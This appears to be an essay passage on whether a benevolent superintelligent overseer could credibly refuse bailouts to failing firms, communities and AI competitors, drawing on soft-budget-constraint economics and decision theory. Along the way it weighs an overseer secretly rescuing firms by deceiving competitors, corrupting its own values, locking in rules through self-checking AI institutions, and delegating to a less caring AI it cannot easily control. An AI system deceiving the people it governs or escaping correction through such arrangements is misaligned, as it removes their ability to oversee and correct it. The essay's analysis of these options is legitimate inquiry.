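That lender acts to recover its past investment, a motive that a superintelligence could share. According to The New York Review of Books, Hayek argued that central planners could never gather all the necessary knowledge in one place, while Kornai emphasised that they could not provide the right incentives. A superintelligence might know enough to overcome much of Hayek's objection and still face the incentive problem Kornai described.

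Better knowledge would let a superintelligence screen out many poor projects, but the outcomes of some would probably remain unpredictable. It may be impossible to tell whether a line of basic research will succeed without doing the work. And if the competitor is an AI almost as capable as the overseer, its plans could be harder to assess than a human manager's.

A benevolent superintelligence would also still want to prevent spillovers, in which one firm's collapse threatens others. It could judge better than the officials of 2008 which failures would spread, so it might avoid some rescues that governments make out of uncertainty. But collapses that threaten other firms could be more common among AI competitors, since firms that rely on copies of the same model may all make the same mistake.

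A benevolent superintelligence would also keep the motive of sympathy. In Kornai's account of hospital rescues, politicians act from sympathy as well as fear of losing votes. A benevolent superintelligence would not have that fear, but its sympathy might be stronger than any government's. It could know exactly how a closure would affect every patient, nurse and supplier, including people who would never appear on television or write to a minister.

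That knowledge would sometimes be a reason for closure. Suppose closing a hospital would cost 200 patients the equivalent of 5 units of money each, a total of 1,000, but would save a million taxpayers 0.002 units each, a total of 2,000. A politician hears from the patients and almost never from the taxpayers, so the hospital stays open. An overseer that cared equally about all of them would close it. A superintelligence might therefore refuse some rescues that governments make because the people harmed by closure are visible.

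Rescue decisions are difficult when the full count of gains and losses favours a rescue and competitors can influence that count. Dijkstra found that an altruist who moves last can reach her best outcome only if a selfish party "cannot manipulate the price of his own payoff". This price is roughly what the altruist must give up to make the other party a little better off. A town council that neglects its water pumps lowers it, because even a small repair grant would then do its residents a great deal of good, while the same grant would do little for a town that had maintained its pumps. A kind and perfectly informed overseer would therefore give the money to the town that neglected its pumps.

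A superintelligence might also feel more responsible for failures than governments do. A minister can say that a firm lost to its rivals and that the state had nothing to do with it. A singleton that set the taxes, shared out the land and could reverse any of it would find this harder to say, since every competitor would own only what the singleton had let it keep. Refusing a rescue would then look more like deciding which competitor fails than like staying out of the contest.

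### Greater means

Governments sometimes refuse because they can't afford to pay. A superintelligence that made the economy much more productive would have this excuse less often.

Abundance would make some poor projects worth starting. In the earlier worked example, a finished poor project had a total value of 1.5 and took two payments of 1. If better technology cut each payment to 0.7, the project would cost 1.4 and no longer be a mistake. But cheaper help would also soften the budget constraint for worse projects. When the second payment was 1, the overseer would have closed a project with a total value of 0.9. At 0.7, finishing it gains 0.2 and closing it gains only 0.1, so the overseer pays. Managers who once expected closure would now apply, and each such project would waste 0.5.

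A richer overseer could therefore waste less on each rescue and still rescue far more often. Total waste could rise or fall, depending on how many worse projects were proposed.

### Firms, communities and minds

The competitors discussed so far are organisations, and most of the harm from closing them falls on people who survive the closure. If a human firm closes, its workers lose wages and perhaps friends and standing. A rich overseer could easily replace the wages and help with the other losses.

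The loss of a community is harder to compensate. Suppose a religious settlement of 300 people can no longer support itself. The overseer could pay each member generously to move, but the members may value living together by their own rules more than anything the money would buy, and they could lose their language or rituals as they scattered. Such communities are also the competitors that matter most to Bostrom's "internal ecology". An overseer that valued their variety as a safeguard would be reluctant to lose any of them, even though variety helps correct mistakes only if unsuccessful ways of living eventually give way or change.

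Some competitors might be AI systems, and people disagree about whether such systems have, or could have, experiences that matter morally. If they could, closing a firm that consisted of a single AI might amount to killing it.

Counting the value of an AI's life would change some decisions in favour of rescue. In the earlier example, the caring overseer closed a project that poisoned a river because finishing it was worth 0.05 and closing it was worth 0.1. If an AI ran the project and would die with it, valuing the rest of its life at more than 0.05 would reverse the decision.

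The effect on waste depends on a dispute in population ethics, which concerns decisions about who will exist. Suppose that starting a project creates an AI to run it, that closing the project ends the AI's life, and that this life is worth 0.5. In the original example, a poor project was worth finishing but not worth starting if its total value was between 1.1 and 2. Some philosophers think that creating a good life is a benefit in itself. An overseer that agreed would count the 0.5 both before and after the project began. Excluding the value of the AI's life, the range would shift to between 0.6 and 1.5 but would be no wider.

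Other philosophers hold that nobody loses anything by never being created, although a being that already exists can lose a great deal by dying. An overseer with this view would count the 0.5 only after the project had begun. It would rescue projects worth more than 0.6 but regret having started any worth less than 2, so the range would be 0.5 wider. On this view, creating the AI widens the gap between what the overseer wants before the project and what it wants once it has begun, just as spending the set-up cost does.

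An overseer could close an AI without killing it, by storing it to restart later or finding it other work, much as a dismissed employee can join another firm. Storage with no prospect of a restart is harder to distinguish from death. Developers might also create AIs that don't mind being closed. That would give the overseer less reason to rescue them, but it would also weaken their incentive to avoid failure.

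AIs that copy themselves could exhaust even very large resources. If an overseer had a million units of computing power and guaranteed one to every AI, a population of 1,000 AIs that doubled every month would exceed the supply in ten months. The overseer would then have to limit copying, reduce each AI's share, or let some AIs die. Scarcity would again give it a reason to refuse rescue, but refusing would be much worse than closing a steelworks.

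### Whether counting the harm of rescue is enough

A benevolent superintelligence would presumably know how rescues affect competitors' behaviour. If rescues make competitors careless, and that carelessness hurts people, an overseer that cares about those people should count the harm and refuse. This is a good reply to the view that kindness must always favour the competitor in front of the overseer. But the theory of soft budget constraints doesn't assume that overseers are short-sighted or forget about later competitors.

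But once a competitor has failed, a refusal can only affect what other competitors expect, and a single case may hardly change that.

In the worked example, managers with poor projects apply if they think the chance of a rescue is above 25 percent. Suppose they estimate this chance from the last hundred failures, and the overseer rescued every one. If it refuses the next competitor, their estimate falls only to 99 percent, so they still apply. An overseer that weighed this refusal by itself would correctly find that it caused harm and deterred no one, and it would find the same in the next case and the one after that.

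An overseer that planned further ahead would see that 76 refusals in a row would bring the chance down to 24 percent. Each refusal makes the outcome worse by 0.4, so the total loss would be about 30. Keeping poor projects away would then gain 0.2 on each later project drawn, which would make up the loss after 152 projects. A superintelligence that expected to govern for centuries could easily decide this was worthwhile. If the failing competitors were minds and closure killed them, the loss could be far greater.

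A gentler option is to rescue competitors secretly. In Kornai's sense, a firm's budget constraint is soft when the firm expects to be rescued, so a rescue that nobody detected would leave budget constraints as hard as before. Bostrom's nearly invisible singleton might arrange for a failing firm to receive a large order from a new customer. But competitors would eventually notice that firms in trouble always got lucky, and an overseer that valued honesty might not want to deceive them.

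The calculation about 76 refusals also assumes that competitors judge the overseer by its record. Like the manager in Schaffer's game, they might instead use its values to predict what it would prefer to do if they failed. If they already knew that it cared about them and had the means to help, they might see even a long run of refusals as a policy it would gladly abandon.

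## Ways a benevolent superintelligence could make failure credible

Competitors won't believe a refusal to rescue them if the overseer would gladly abandon it. To convince them, the overseer has to arrange things so that it would be unwilling or unable to rescue a competitor that failed. Economists have worked out several ways for governments and central banks to do this, and philosophers have asked whether a good agent could use them.

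### A reputation worth keeping

An overseer might refuse a rescue because giving in once would cost it a useful reputation. Suppose managers believe that it lets failing projects close, but would give up this belief for good if they ever saw a rescue. In the worked example, a rescue gains 0.4 at once, and the loss of discipline then costs 0.2 on every later project drawn. Comparing the two takes a discount factor, δ, which is the value the overseer puts on a benefit one period from now relative to the same benefit today. With one new project each period, it should refuse if

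0.2(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) ≥ 0.4.

The sum in brackets equals δ/(1 − δ), so the condition holds when δ is at least 2/3.

A patient overseer passes this test easily, because it requires a discount factor of only 2/3. If a period is a year, someone with that discount factor would rather have 100 today than 149 next year. The test is easier still with many competitors, because they all watch the same record. With 100 new projects a year, a single rescue would lose the overseer 20 a year by weakening discipline, so a discount factor of 0.02 would be enough. But if 100 projects failed together, rescuing them would gain 40, and the overseer would again need a discount factor of 2/3.

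However, patience doesn't determine what managers believe. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" after Twenty-Five Years*, notes that reputation can discipline a policymaker with full discretion if nobody is too impatient, but that when players are very patient (a discount factor close to one), a repeated game of this kind has many equilibria, meaning sets of expectations and actions that confirm each other.

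A soft budget constraint can be self-fulfilling. If managers expect a rescue whatever the overseer did last time, refusing one causes a loss of 0.4 without changing their expectations, so the overseer rescues them and confirms what they expected. Much therefore depends on what competitors expect at the start, and if they hear that the overseer is a superintelligence that cares about everyone, they will probably expect to be rescued. The overseer could try to change their expectations with little harm by first refusing to rescue shops and restaurants, whose staff can easily find other work. But hospital managers might reasonably conclude that those refusals don't show how it would treat hospitals.

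Stokey also looks at how easily the public can check what a policymaker is doing. The public can see whether a central bank has kept a promise to fix the exchange rate. But if the bank promises slow money growth, people may have to judge it by inflation, which also moves for reasons outside the bank's control, so a bank that has kept its word can lose its reputation through bad luck. Building on work by Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe, Stokey shows that promising a fixed exchange rate can be the better choice even if it makes inflation more variable.

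The same reasoning favours crude rules about rescues, such as never paying a firm that has defaulted on its debts, because anyone can check whether the overseer has kept them. An overseer that promises to save only deserving firms may make better decisions, but outsiders can't tell a justified exception from weakness. The problem is worse for a superintelligence whose reasons nobody else can follow.

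### Rules that outlast the temptation

An overseer that could not break its rule would not need a reputation for following it. Kydland and Prescott made the classic case for such rules in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). The government they describe is rational, looks ahead and wants to maximise its citizens' well-being (Nobel Prize, 2004), but it can still do worse by choosing the best policy at each moment than by following a rule.

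"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where nobody ought to build. If people knew that the government would never pay for dams and levees, they would live elsewhere. But once the houses are there, protecting them is worth the cost. People expect this protection, so they build houses on the flood plain, and the army's engineers then build the dams and levees.

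A simplified version of Kydland and Prescott's algebra shows what goes wrong. Let π be the amount of protection the government provides, and let x be the amount people build, which depends on the protection they expect, so that x = X(π). Social welfare is S(x, π). A government that could choose π in advance and stick to it would set

∂S/∂π + (∂S/∂x)(dX/dπ) = 0.

The second term is the harm from the extra building that protection encourages. Once the houses are built, the amount of building (x) no longer responds to the level of protection (π), so the government sets only the first term to zero and builds too many levees.

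A simple rule for flood plains would be "no flood relief, period", as the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* puts it. Governments do keep some rules of this kind. Kydland and Prescott point out that once somebody has invented a drug, society would gain by cancelling the patent and letting everyone make it. Yet few people would seriously recommend this, because they understand that it would discourage later inventors. The patent example is encouraging, but patent holders have lawyers and a strong interest in keeping the rule, while the taxpayers who gain from a refused rescue are scattered and mostly unaware that they gain.

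An overseer might also bind itself by making its help useless. Maskin and Xu describe a model by Yingyi Qian in which a socialist state keeps prices so low that goods run short. A second loan is useless to a manager who can't buy steel with it, so managers with poor projects don't start them. Consumers suffer from the shortage but may still be better off, because poor projects no longer compete with them for goods. A superintelligence that could produce more steel at will would find this hard to imitate.

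It might do better to put the rule in the hands of another AI. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* sketches how an institution run by AI could keep its original purpose indefinitely:

1. Its founders write a constitution and give an AI the goal of enforcing it.
2. They give the AI enough power to do so.
3. They store copies of the AI in several places, so that nobody can easily destroy it.
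4. As the AIs that enforce the constitution learn and change, the original is reloaded from time to time to check that they still have the same goals.

The piece compares such an institution to a Supreme Court that could ask the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman had argued at greater length that institutions like this could keep to complicated goals for millions of years.

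A no-rescue rule that nobody could change would be very credible, but it would stay in force even if it proved to be a mistake or an unforeseen disaster ruined every hospital at once. The founders could write in exceptions, and an AI could apply far subtler ones than a court can. But competitors will try to qualify for any exception, so it would have to depend on events they cannot cause. An earthquake is a better trigger than insolvency, though even help after earthquakes weakens people's incentive to avoid building on fault lines.

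Stokey gives a further argument for accepting some rigidity. In one of her models, power passes at random between a farsighted government and a short-sighted one. A simple, well-designed rule greatly restrains the short-sighted government and does little harm to the farsighted one, so it is worth having if short-sighted governments are common enough. A superintelligence is unlikely to be short-sighted, but the people directing it might be, and later changes to its goals might make it worse.

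### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Some decision theorists think that a sufficiently rational agent wouldn't need an external rule. In the models so far, the overseer asks what each available act would cause from that moment on. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) proposes that an agent instead ask what would happen if its way of deciding led to a given choice, both here and wherever somebody has predicted that choice.

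The standard illustration is Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, who is dying in the desert. A driver who is very good at reading people will take him to town only if he will pay on arrival. Once he is in town, paying gains him nothing. A hitchhiker who considers only the consequences of paying now would therefore refuse, and the driver, foreseeing this, would leave him in the desert. A hitchhiker who follows functional decision theory pays, because the driver's prediction depended on the same decision. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, gives a similar result, because the agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it was in.

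An overseer that reasoned like this would compare whole policies when a project failed. In the worked example, refusing every rescue yields 0.72 per project drawn if managers foresee the refusals, and rescuing every project yields 0.52. The overseer would therefore refuse, even though rescuing the failed project would be worth 0.4 more in that case.

This works only to the extent that managers predict the overseer correctly. Suppose that a share m of the managers with poor projects can tell that it will refuse, while the others assume that a kind overseer always pays. The others start their projects, the overseer closes them, and each closure leaves a loss of 0.9. The policy of refusing then yields

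0.72 − 0.4 × 0.9 × (1 − m),

which is better than 0.52 only if m is above about 44 percent. Below that, an overseer that chose the best policy would choose to rescue everybody.

Most competitors could not inspect the reasoning of an overseer far more capable than they are. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares modelling another agent's decisions to judging it by its reputation, and for a human firm the two might be the same. Competitors that were advanced AIs might be able to inspect the overseer's reasoning better, especially if it let them examine its code.

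### Can a good overseer mean it?

A manager who understood the overseer perfectly might find that it could not sincerely intend to refuse a bailout. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka raised this problem about nuclear weapons. He imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because spies would probably discover a bluff. If the attack came, retaliation would punish the leaders who ordered it and stop them from dominating the world. But it would kill many millions of innocent people and might wipe out humanity, so the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

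Kavka first argued that it can be right to intend something that it would be wrong to do. We normally judge an intention by the act it aims at, because it usually matters only if it leads to that act. But a nation's deterrent intention has effects of its own, because if it works, it prevents a disaster and the nation never has to do the terrible thing it intended. Kavka thought that when the stakes are high enough, these effects determine whether the intention is right.

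Kavka then argued that a rational and morally good agent can't form the intention, and he called such an agent "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". The agent knows that it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. It wouldn't be good if it didn't treat those reasons as decisive, and it wouldn't be rational if it did but was still disposed to retaliate. If it vowed to retaliate anyway, it would only be trying to form the intention.

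The agent can make failure credible by making its own values worse. Kavka concluded that it could be right for a good person to try to corrupt himself, perhaps through re-education, until he cared more about revenge than about innocent lives. He also concluded that it could be wrong for someone already vengeful to reform.

A caring overseer is in a milder version of this position, since it wants managers to expect closures it would rather not carry out. The staff who would suffer from a closure may have had no part in starting the project. A superintelligence might be able to rewrite its own values more reliably than a person could, but it would then have to trust the altered version with all its power. Kavka suspected that we most admire the person who sincerely tries to corrupt himself and fails, but an overseer that failed in this way would go on rescuing everybody.

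The philosopher David Gauthier argued that if adopting a policy of deterrence is rational, then carrying it out is rational too, even when the act would make no sense by itself. His argument resembles functional decision theory. By this reasoning, a good overseer could refuse a rescue without becoming any less good, because the refusal is part of the best policy.

David Lewis rejected this step in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), arguing that forming an intention to retaliate and later retaliating are different actions, and that the first can be right while the second is wrong. He thought that someone who forms the intention and is ready to act on it is a strange mixture of good and evil, and he saw no need for a single verdict on that person.

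Kavka had a related objection to judging acts by rules. If the rules include an exception for cases where an enormous amount is at stake, the paradoxes return, but without that exception the rules give too little weight to catastrophe. An overseer with a policy of never rescuing hospitals would face the same choice if thousands of patients were about to die.

The central question is whether the poor projects that a policy has already prevented give the overseer any reason to close one that started anyway. Gauthier says they do. On Lewis's view they don't, because nothing the overseer does now can affect them. But Lewis also pointed out that the paradox disappears when retaliation serves some further purpose, such as protecting a reputation that someone has staked on it. An overseer watched by thousands of future competitors usually has such a purpose. So even on Lewis's view, a good overseer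 could intend to refuse most rescues, as long as its refusals still affected what others expected. The paradox remains for a failure that nobody else will hear about, and for one so terrible that no gain in discipline could make up for it.

### Giving the decision to someone who cares less

Kavka mentions that one can also make a threat believable by handing it to somebody eager to carry it out, or to a machine that does so automatically. Central banking has a gentler version. In Kydland and Prescott's model of inflation, unemployment falls only if prices rise faster than people expected, so the government is tempted to raise inflation unexpectedly. People anticipate this and expect higher inflation, so the country gets the inflation but no extra jobs.

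Kenneth Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) proposes that the government appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In Stokey's version of the inflation model, inflation without commitment settles at bα/a, where a is the weight given to the harm from inflation and bα reflects the temptation to create surprise inflation. A banker who gives that harm twice the usual weight therefore halves inflation, just by doing what seems best to him at the time.

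An overseer could likewise let a less caring AI decide on rescues. In the worked example, closing the poor project is financially better by 0.4, but finishing it is worth 0.8 more to the manager and other people. An AI that gave their interests less than half the weight it gave to money would close the project, and managers would know this.

Rogoff's banker does too little about unemployment when the economy suffers a genuine shock, and the AI would make the same kind of mistake. If an earthquake damaged a good hospital, repairing it might lose 0.5 in money and be worth 0.9 to patients. An AI that gave patients 40 percent of their proper weight would count that benefit as only 0.36 and close the hospital. Rogoff's answer was to choose a banker who is only moderately strict, and an overseer could choose a moderately strict delegate.

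The overseer could still overrule its delegate. The economist Bennett McCallum objected in the 1990s that such arrangements only relocate the commitment problem, because a government that would break its own promise can also dismiss the central banker. In practice, central banks keep some independence because dismissing a governor is slow and public, and may need the agreement of a legislature or a court. A singleton faces none of these obstacles unless it creates them itself.

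A benevolent superintelligence could make its refusals credible by giving the delegate its own funds and the means to defend them. The overseer would then no longer have the final say over rescues, much as Germany was not free to keep its savings-bank guarantees once the European Union had ordered it to end them. But the overseer would also have built a powerful AI that cares less about people and that it cannot easily control. If the delegate controlled only a rescue fund, the worst it could do would be to withhold needed help. An overseer might accept that risk for bakeries and software firms but not for hospitals.

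### Knowing less about why a competitor failed

A well-informed overseer may find it harder to refuse a bailout because it can see what excuses the failure. Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, showed that an employer who can more easily learn about an employee's performance may find it harder to commit to threats, which can weaken incentives.

Suppose a manager values her job at 10. Working hard lowers her welfare by 3 and reduces her chance of failure from 60 to 20 percent. If the overseer sees only whether she failed, it will dismiss her for failing, because managers who fail are on average less able than their replacements. Hard work then reduces her risk of dismissal by 40 percentage points. That reduction is worth 4 to her, which is more than the 3 she loses by working hard, so she works hard.

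Now suppose the overseer can also find out how able she is, and that half of the managers who fail turn out to be worth keeping. If she doesn't know which half she would be in, hard work reduces her risk of dismissal by only 20 points. That reduction is worth 2 to her, so she stops working hard. The overseer makes a better decision about each manager who fails, but more managers fail.

Cowen and Glazer (1996) reached a similar conclusion about prizes that go to anyone who performs above a certain level. They showed that people may shirk more when the judge is better informed, and that an employer may therefore want to limit monitoring even if it is free. One reason is that candidates can stop at the required level if the judge measures their performance exactly, but have a reason to aim above it if the judge might make errors.

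Maskin and Xu describe a model by Klaus Schmidt in which privatisation hardens a failing firm's budget constraint because the government no longer has inside information about the firm's costs. They also cite Antoine Faure-Grimaud and Jean-Charles Rochet, who argued that a troubled bank may do better under new managers because the new managers know its borrowers less well. The old managers would be more tempted to refinance a borrower because they could get more out of it by doing so.

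A superintelligence might not be able to stay ignorant. A failing hospital would send it every reason to make an exception, and a caring overseer would want to read them. Competitors would also have to believe that it didn't know, which is difficult to prove. Promising to ignore the information wouldn't be enough, because the superintelligence would want to break that promise too.

When deciding whether to rescue a firm, the overseer would have to be unable to find out why it was failing. It could choose not to install monitoring, or let firms keep their internal records under encryption that it couldn't break. It would still need to watch for dangerous projects, such as work on biological weapons, but a system that looked only for those wouldn't need to record whether a bakery's manager had been careless or unlucky. Most people would probably welcome the privacy, too.

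### Spotting poor projects before they start

Being able to identify poor projects before they begin would help an overseer, even though ignorance can help it after a failure. The lender in Dewatripont and Maskin's model funds poor projects only because it can't recognise them in advance, so an overseer with perfect foresight would fund none and have none to rescue.

The Soviet Union tried to screen projects in advance. Yingyi Qian and Chenggang Xu modelled the results in a 1998 paper that Maskin and Xu summarise. In their model, the innovator learns what a project will cost only during the research stage, and the investors don't learn it then. Innovators with expensive projects give up as soon as they learn the cost if they expect no further money, but carry on if they expect the state to pay. A state that can't stop projects later therefore relies on committees and experts to reject them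 at the start.

An invented example shows how good the screening has to be. Each project costs 0.5 for research and another 2 for development. Half of the projects, the cheap ones, are then complete and return 4 on average. The expensive half need 3 more to return the same amount. Spending the 3 is worthwhile at that stage, but an expensive project loses 1.5 overall, while a cheap one gains 1.5.

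| Share of expensive projects rejected in advance | Average gain if the state finishes every project it starts | Average gain if innovators give up on expensive projects after research |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

These gains are per project proposed, and they leave out the cost and delay of screening. A state that finishes every project it starts has to reject two-thirds of the expensive projects in advance to match an economy that doesn't screen.

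Qian and Xu's model implies that screening works best where the science is already well understood. Maskin and Xu give Soviet aerospace as an example, because engineers knew the relevant physics from the start. Computer science was still new when the Soviet Union began building computers, and the Soviet computer industry did badly.

Two industries are a small sample, and aerospace had military priority. Soviet officials also ended some aerospace projects before they were finished. In 1939, for example, they stopped research on steam engines for aircraft despite the money already spent. The industry may therefore have succeeded partly because officials closed projects, and not only because they chose them well.

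The pattern is still plausible for a superintelligence. It could probably predict the cost of a bridge or a conventional factory almost perfectly, so it would rarely be left with a half-built project that it should not have started. Its predictions would be less reliable at the edge of its knowledge, where rival attempts are also most useful. If an overseer knew which of five battery designs would work best, it would have no reason to fund a race between them. An overseer that could predict well enough to avoid all rescues would therefore not need competition for much, except to encourage effort and to let people try things for themselves, which they value.

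### Closing the organisation and protecting the people

A caring overseer rescues firms largely for the sake of the people in them, so refusing might be easier if those people had other protection. Lixing Li drew this conclusion from Chinese state firms and recommended a proper social security system.

Cash compensation alone may do less than expected to make an overseer willing to let a firm fail. If a closure costs 100 workers 10,000 each, compensating them in full only moves the loss of one million to taxpayers. An overseer that only added up money would be as reluctant to close the firm as before. Compensation helps because a million people losing 1 each does less harm than 100 people losing 10,000 each. Finding the workers equally good jobs helps more, because they then lose much less in the first place.

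Whether discipline survives depends on how protection affects the people who start projects. American bankruptcy law offers some evidence. The owner of a failed unincorporated business is personally liable for its debts but can cancel them by going bankrupt, and some states let bankrupt owners keep far more of their home's value than others do. Wei Fan and Michelle White found in *Personal Bankruptcy and the Level of Entrepreneurial Activity* (2003) that households were 35 percent more likely to own a business in states that protected the whole home than in states that protected little of its value.

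Some of those extra businesses were presumably poor ones, but lenders in the generous states became stricter. Jeremy Berkowitz and White reported in *Bankruptcy and Small Firms' Access to Credit* (2004) that small firms there were more likely to be refused a loan and paid higher interest when they got one. Protecting owners had left more of the job of disciplining firms to creditors, who could still lose money. This would not have happened if the creditors had also expected a rescue.

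A French reform in 2002 is more encouraging. It let unemployed people start a business without losing their right to benefits if the business failed. Johan Hombert, Antoinette Schoar and colleagues found in *Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity?* (2020) that the new firms were smaller on average than those founded before the reform, but just as likely to survive and to hire people. In this case, insuring founders did not bring in many hopeless projects. But the founders still risked their time and often their savings, and a very rich overseer might protect those as well.

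In the worked example, protecting managers makes the overseer's credibility matter more. The manager of a poor project loses 0.1 if it is closed, and applies if the chance of rescue seems higher than 25 percent. If insurance reduced that loss to 0.02, a chance of about 6 percent would be enough, so the overseer would have to refuse rescue almost every time to deter these managers.

Treating managers harshly gives them a reason to hide trouble. Maskin and Xu describe a model of this problem in banks by Philippe Aghion, Patrick Bolton and Steven Fries. If a bank's manager expects to lose her job when the state recapitalises the bank, she may conceal its losses by renewing bad loans, which lets failing firms survive. If she is sure of keeping her job, she may exaggerate the losses to get more money. Aghion and colleagues suggested that the state instead buy the bad loans, on a scale of prices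 designed so that managers would gain from neither lie. An overseer might similarly treat managers better if they admitted a failure early.

Protecting everyone else makes the other devices easier to use. Suppose that good jobs elsewhere cut the benefit of a rescue to workers and others from 0.4 to 0.1. The overseer would then gain only 0.1 from a rescue, and would lose about 0.32 on each later project instead of 0.2, because a finished poor project would do less good for the same money. A discount factor of about a quarter would be enough to keep it from rescuing anyone, provided that managers believed it would refuse.

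This approach suits factories and banks best, because their staff can leave and work elsewhere. It offers less to a religious settlement whose members want to stay together. An AI that makes up its entire firm would need a guarantee that it could keep running after the firm closed.
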